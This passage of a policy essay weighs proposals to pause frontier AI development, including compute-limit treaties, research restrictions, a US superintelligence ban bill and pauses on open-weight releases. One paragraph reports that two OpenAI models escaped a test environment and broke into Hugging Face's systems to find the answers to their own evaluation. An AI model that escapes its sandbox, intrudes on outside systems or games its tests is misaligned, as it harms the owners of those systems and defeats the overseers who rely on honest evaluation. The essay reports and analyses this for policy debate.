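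These restrictions would affect universities far more than the compute limit would. A professor who never uses more than eight chips might no longer be allowed to publish a more efficient training method or teach it to students. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work. They cite as a precedent the American law on nuclear secrets, which restricts certain information as soon as anyone produces it, even outside the government. Whether the US constitution allows this for private research is still unresolved.

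Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, thinks that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. If he is right, only a brief pause could leave academics unrestricted, because over several years their published methods would gradually let others train dangerous models below the compute limit. The objection would then be partly right, since a threshold without research restrictions would work only for a while.

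Enforcement would also be difficult. Governments could interview researchers regularly about their work, but researchers could move to countries that did not cooperate, and states might refuse to open their classified programmes to inspectors. The small number of top experts would help, since a government could hardly recruit many of them unnoticed.

Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The treaty would let people keep using existing models. This seemed reasonable in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues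 saw no obvious sign that running those models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Their view now looks doubtful for the strongest models. If those models can substantially speed it up, inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as what they train.

### Untracked chips and countries that refuse

A compute limit binds only developers whose chips the authorities can find. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, and states may not want inspectors in their military data centres. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but Barnett points out that the number of untracked chips matters as well as their share. About 400 hidden H100s would be a tiny fraction of the world's supply, yet they could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in three months.

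The treaty would also be meant to restrict countries that didn't join. They would find it hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, though their companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, in the extreme case, act to disrupt the project.

A compute threshold could hardly work without China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. On these estimates, Chinese companies pose most of the near-term risk of overtaking the paused labs.

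A common limit would apply equally to both countries, unlike export controls meant to preserve an American lead. But it would require China to accept American inspectors in its data centres, and senior Chinese advisers have rejected even a slowdown. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as confidence-building and information-sharing.

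### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

An American bill introduced in September 2026 would define a pause mainly by what AI systems can do. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, the bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules. The summary gives no compute threshold. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Greg Casar, the bill's House sponsor, said it would not pause all AI.

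The bill's reach depends largely on a list of six "precursor" traits. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw the frontier labs' current models, because the sponsors have said today's models can automate research and break into computers.

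Read literally, these provisions would cover open developers in the United States more thoroughly than a compute limit would. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model until it showed one of the traits would break the law no matter how little compute they used. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model that already had one of the traits would apparently break it too.

Defining the ban by capability avoids the problem of algorithmic progress, since a dangerous model remains illegal however little compute its training takes. But nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, which is why Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute, although they would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. A developer might learn only after training a model that it was illegal. This risk is more serious because the criminal penalties, which can reach 20 years in prison, cover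 reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In November Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought that some Republicans might support it. Neither bill could by itself stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from training models in China. The broader one would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Until those measures succeeded, American open-weight companies would have to stop along with the frontier labs, while their Chinese competitors could continue.

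## Pausing the release of open weights

Some supporters of a pause on frontier training also want to stop developers from publishing the weights of very capable models. A limit on training alone would not stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model it had finished the day before the limit took effect. If it did, governments would have to control who ran the model as well as who trained new ones.

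### Containing a trained model

Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models come to around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold such a model, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep undeclared. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger, with nearly 3 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which requires 19 H100s. Serving many users takes much more hardware. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity, but a small group of attackers might manage with less.

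Even an unpublished model is hard to get rid of. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions, and the developer could hide a copy before inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A company might destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Inspectors can at least watch a single company, whereas publication may give the model to thousands of people. If a developer shares the weights only with a chosen group, the authorities may be able to stop them from spreading further, but such arrangements leak. Meta shared its first Llama model this way and the weights got out, as Mowshowitz recalls in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026).

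A release can also make later restraint much harder. If someone published a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, including very small ones. Barnett calls such a release "almost impossible" to reverse. He thinks it would also be difficult, though less so, for governments to recover from losing track of existing chips.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm or to help build a model that would, even if it is harmless as published. Each release gives others a new starting point for such modifications. Barnett admits that nobody can yet measure whether a model has crossed this line, so he wants governments to act early. For now, he wants them to track chips and make developers report dangerous capabilities, so that officials learn of a dangerous model before anyone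 publishes it, but he does not recommend a ban on releases.

### Who would limit releases, and how

The prominent proposals of 2026 would stop only some releases. Mowshowitz, who takes one of the hardest lines, argues that open-weight models beyond some level of ability are unsafe because anyone can remove their safeguards, and that nothing can fix this. He doesn't name the level and concedes that it has proved higher than he expected. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to release instead of a simple choice between open and closed. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that no one is trying to ban open models, but that states will not tolerate the open release of models above a certain level of risk.

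Four measures come up in this debate. All of them allow ordinary small-scale work, so they differ mainly in how they address overtaking and spread.

| Measure | Open developers overtaking paused labs | Spread of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the use of certain models | Little effect beyond lost income | Stops lawful users but not attackers |
| Ban release above a set level | Developers can still train in private, but others lose a starting point | Stops new dangerous releases while it holds |
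| Test every capable model before release | Little effect | Stops releases that fail, if the testers can block them |
| Remove dangerous material from training | Almost no effect | Weakens particular abilities |

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, American officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei rejected the idea in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He is right about the spread of the weights, since an attacker could still download them despite the ban.

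A ban on releasing model weights above a set threshold would address their spread more directly. Governments could base the threshold on training compute, which is fairly easy to check, but a small model distilled from a stronger one might fall below it. A threshold based on capability would cover that model but require testing. Under either threshold, a developer could obey the ban and still overtake the paused labs in private, though funding this might be harder. Webster notes that open releases help Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff, and that they lack the chips to serve many users while also training their next models.

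Testing before release would stop only the models that proved dangerous, but testers would need the power to block a release. American and British government agencies tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed. Moonshot later released the weights anyway. K3's abilities were less worrying than its safeguards. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious result measured, which the strongest comparison models achieved on an average of 20 tasks.

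A regulator might reasonably have passed K3 on those abilities, but should have ignored its safeguards when deciding. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in compute. The Centre for Future Generations counts thousands of open models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Testers therefore need to judge what a model can do after users modify it, and they cannot correct a mistake after release.

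Moonshot tried to make K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous before releasing it in October by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. K3 had solved 33.3%, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the new model's gain, and K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could have used that model instead. Someone with suitable data could also try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro.

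Amodei prefers three other policies: the controls on chips for China that he called for again in September, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two address his main fear, that authoritarian governments will overtake the United States. He thinks whether weights are public is irrelevant to that threat. The most dangerous model, he writes, may be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese military. Testing addresses the spread of capable models, and he accepts that it would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, which threaten it too.

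### The case for continuing to release

The best-known recent defence of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published on 24 July (Fortune, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also expect the resulting competition to lower prices. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix more problems in a model they can inspect.

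In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their own evaluation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked them because the work required submitting real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials in-house, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

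The closed labs could solve part of this problem by giving vetted defenders versions that refuse less, but that would not help a company that needs to keep its data on its own machines. Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 during a pause on new releases, because the model was already public. Over a long pause, though, defenders who relied on open models would have to use increasingly old ones. Mowshowitz mentions a proposal to give researchers who study a model's inner workings access to its weights without putting the weights online, although this still carries some risk of a leak.

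Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and control. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending a population against it would take years. Hugging Face's experience is weak evidence about that case, because a company can repair its servers in days.

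The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Nathan Lambert, who favours open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. He reasoned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. Then came a wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and admits that "fine" may understate the turbulence ahead. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The House committee also cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean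 banks around the end of September used a tool running on a DeepSeek model.

None of this is the disaster some people predicted, but it shows the value of time. Barry estimates that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months, and defenders can use the better closed models to fix security flaws during that time. Pausing only frontier training would let the gap shrink, so there is good reason to also pause open-weight releases, which would lengthen it.

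### Do restrictions protect incumbents?

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic drew particular suspicion because it did not sign the industry letter. Google and OpenAI, its biggest closed-model rivals, did not sign at first but later did, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

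Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". The tests he supports would also apply to closed models and would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia. Mowshowitz adds that critics make the same charge against proposals that would slow and burden only the leading companies.

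That reply works for a training pause and for tests that apply equally to everyone. It works less well for a ban on releases, because closed labs could still sell access to their models while their open competitors could not publish new ones. Customers would then depend more on a few companies, regardless of anyone's motives. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to precautionary policy partly on these grounds. The letter's leading signatories also have interests at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft rents out computers for running them. Those interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic.

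### Enforcing a pause on releases

A pause on releases would leave existing public models in circulation. The American government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down a model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep and share their copies, and nobody could switch those copies off. Mowshowitz notes that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut down their models, exempts open-weight models. At best, a pause would stop the strongest public model from getting much stronger, though fine-tuning would still improve it somewhat.

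Preventing the next release is more practical because few developers can train a stronger model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover most of the companies able to train such a model. They would also notice a violation quickly, since releases are public. An anonymous leak would be harder to punish and would do the same damage, so closed labs would have to protect their weights as well.

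Neither government has adopted such a policy. In the United States, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to buy and later cost billions to remove. Smalley (2026) summarises their 12 recommendations in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, requiring an inventory of the AI components in products, and evaluating Chinese models systematically. The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative.

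The chairmen's main concern is dependence on China, so they want to replace Chinese releases with American ones. This would do little to limit the spread of open models. If the frontier labs paused while the government helped other American companies build strong open models, it might even shift progress to open developers, as the objection predicts. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* goes further in encouraging regular releases. It proposes antitrust protection for cooperation on security between labs that publish capable models on a predictable schedule, but only after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

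Webster argues that China could stop its companies from publishing weights and has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. The releases bring China influence abroad and put pressure on American labs' prices, and officials evidently did not consider Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely, but he thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change it.

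Companies might also release the weights of fewer models for commercial reasons. The House committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing did this, dangerous abilities would spread more slowly, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could keep training models, and foreign governments would find it harder to tell how close those companies were to the paused labs.
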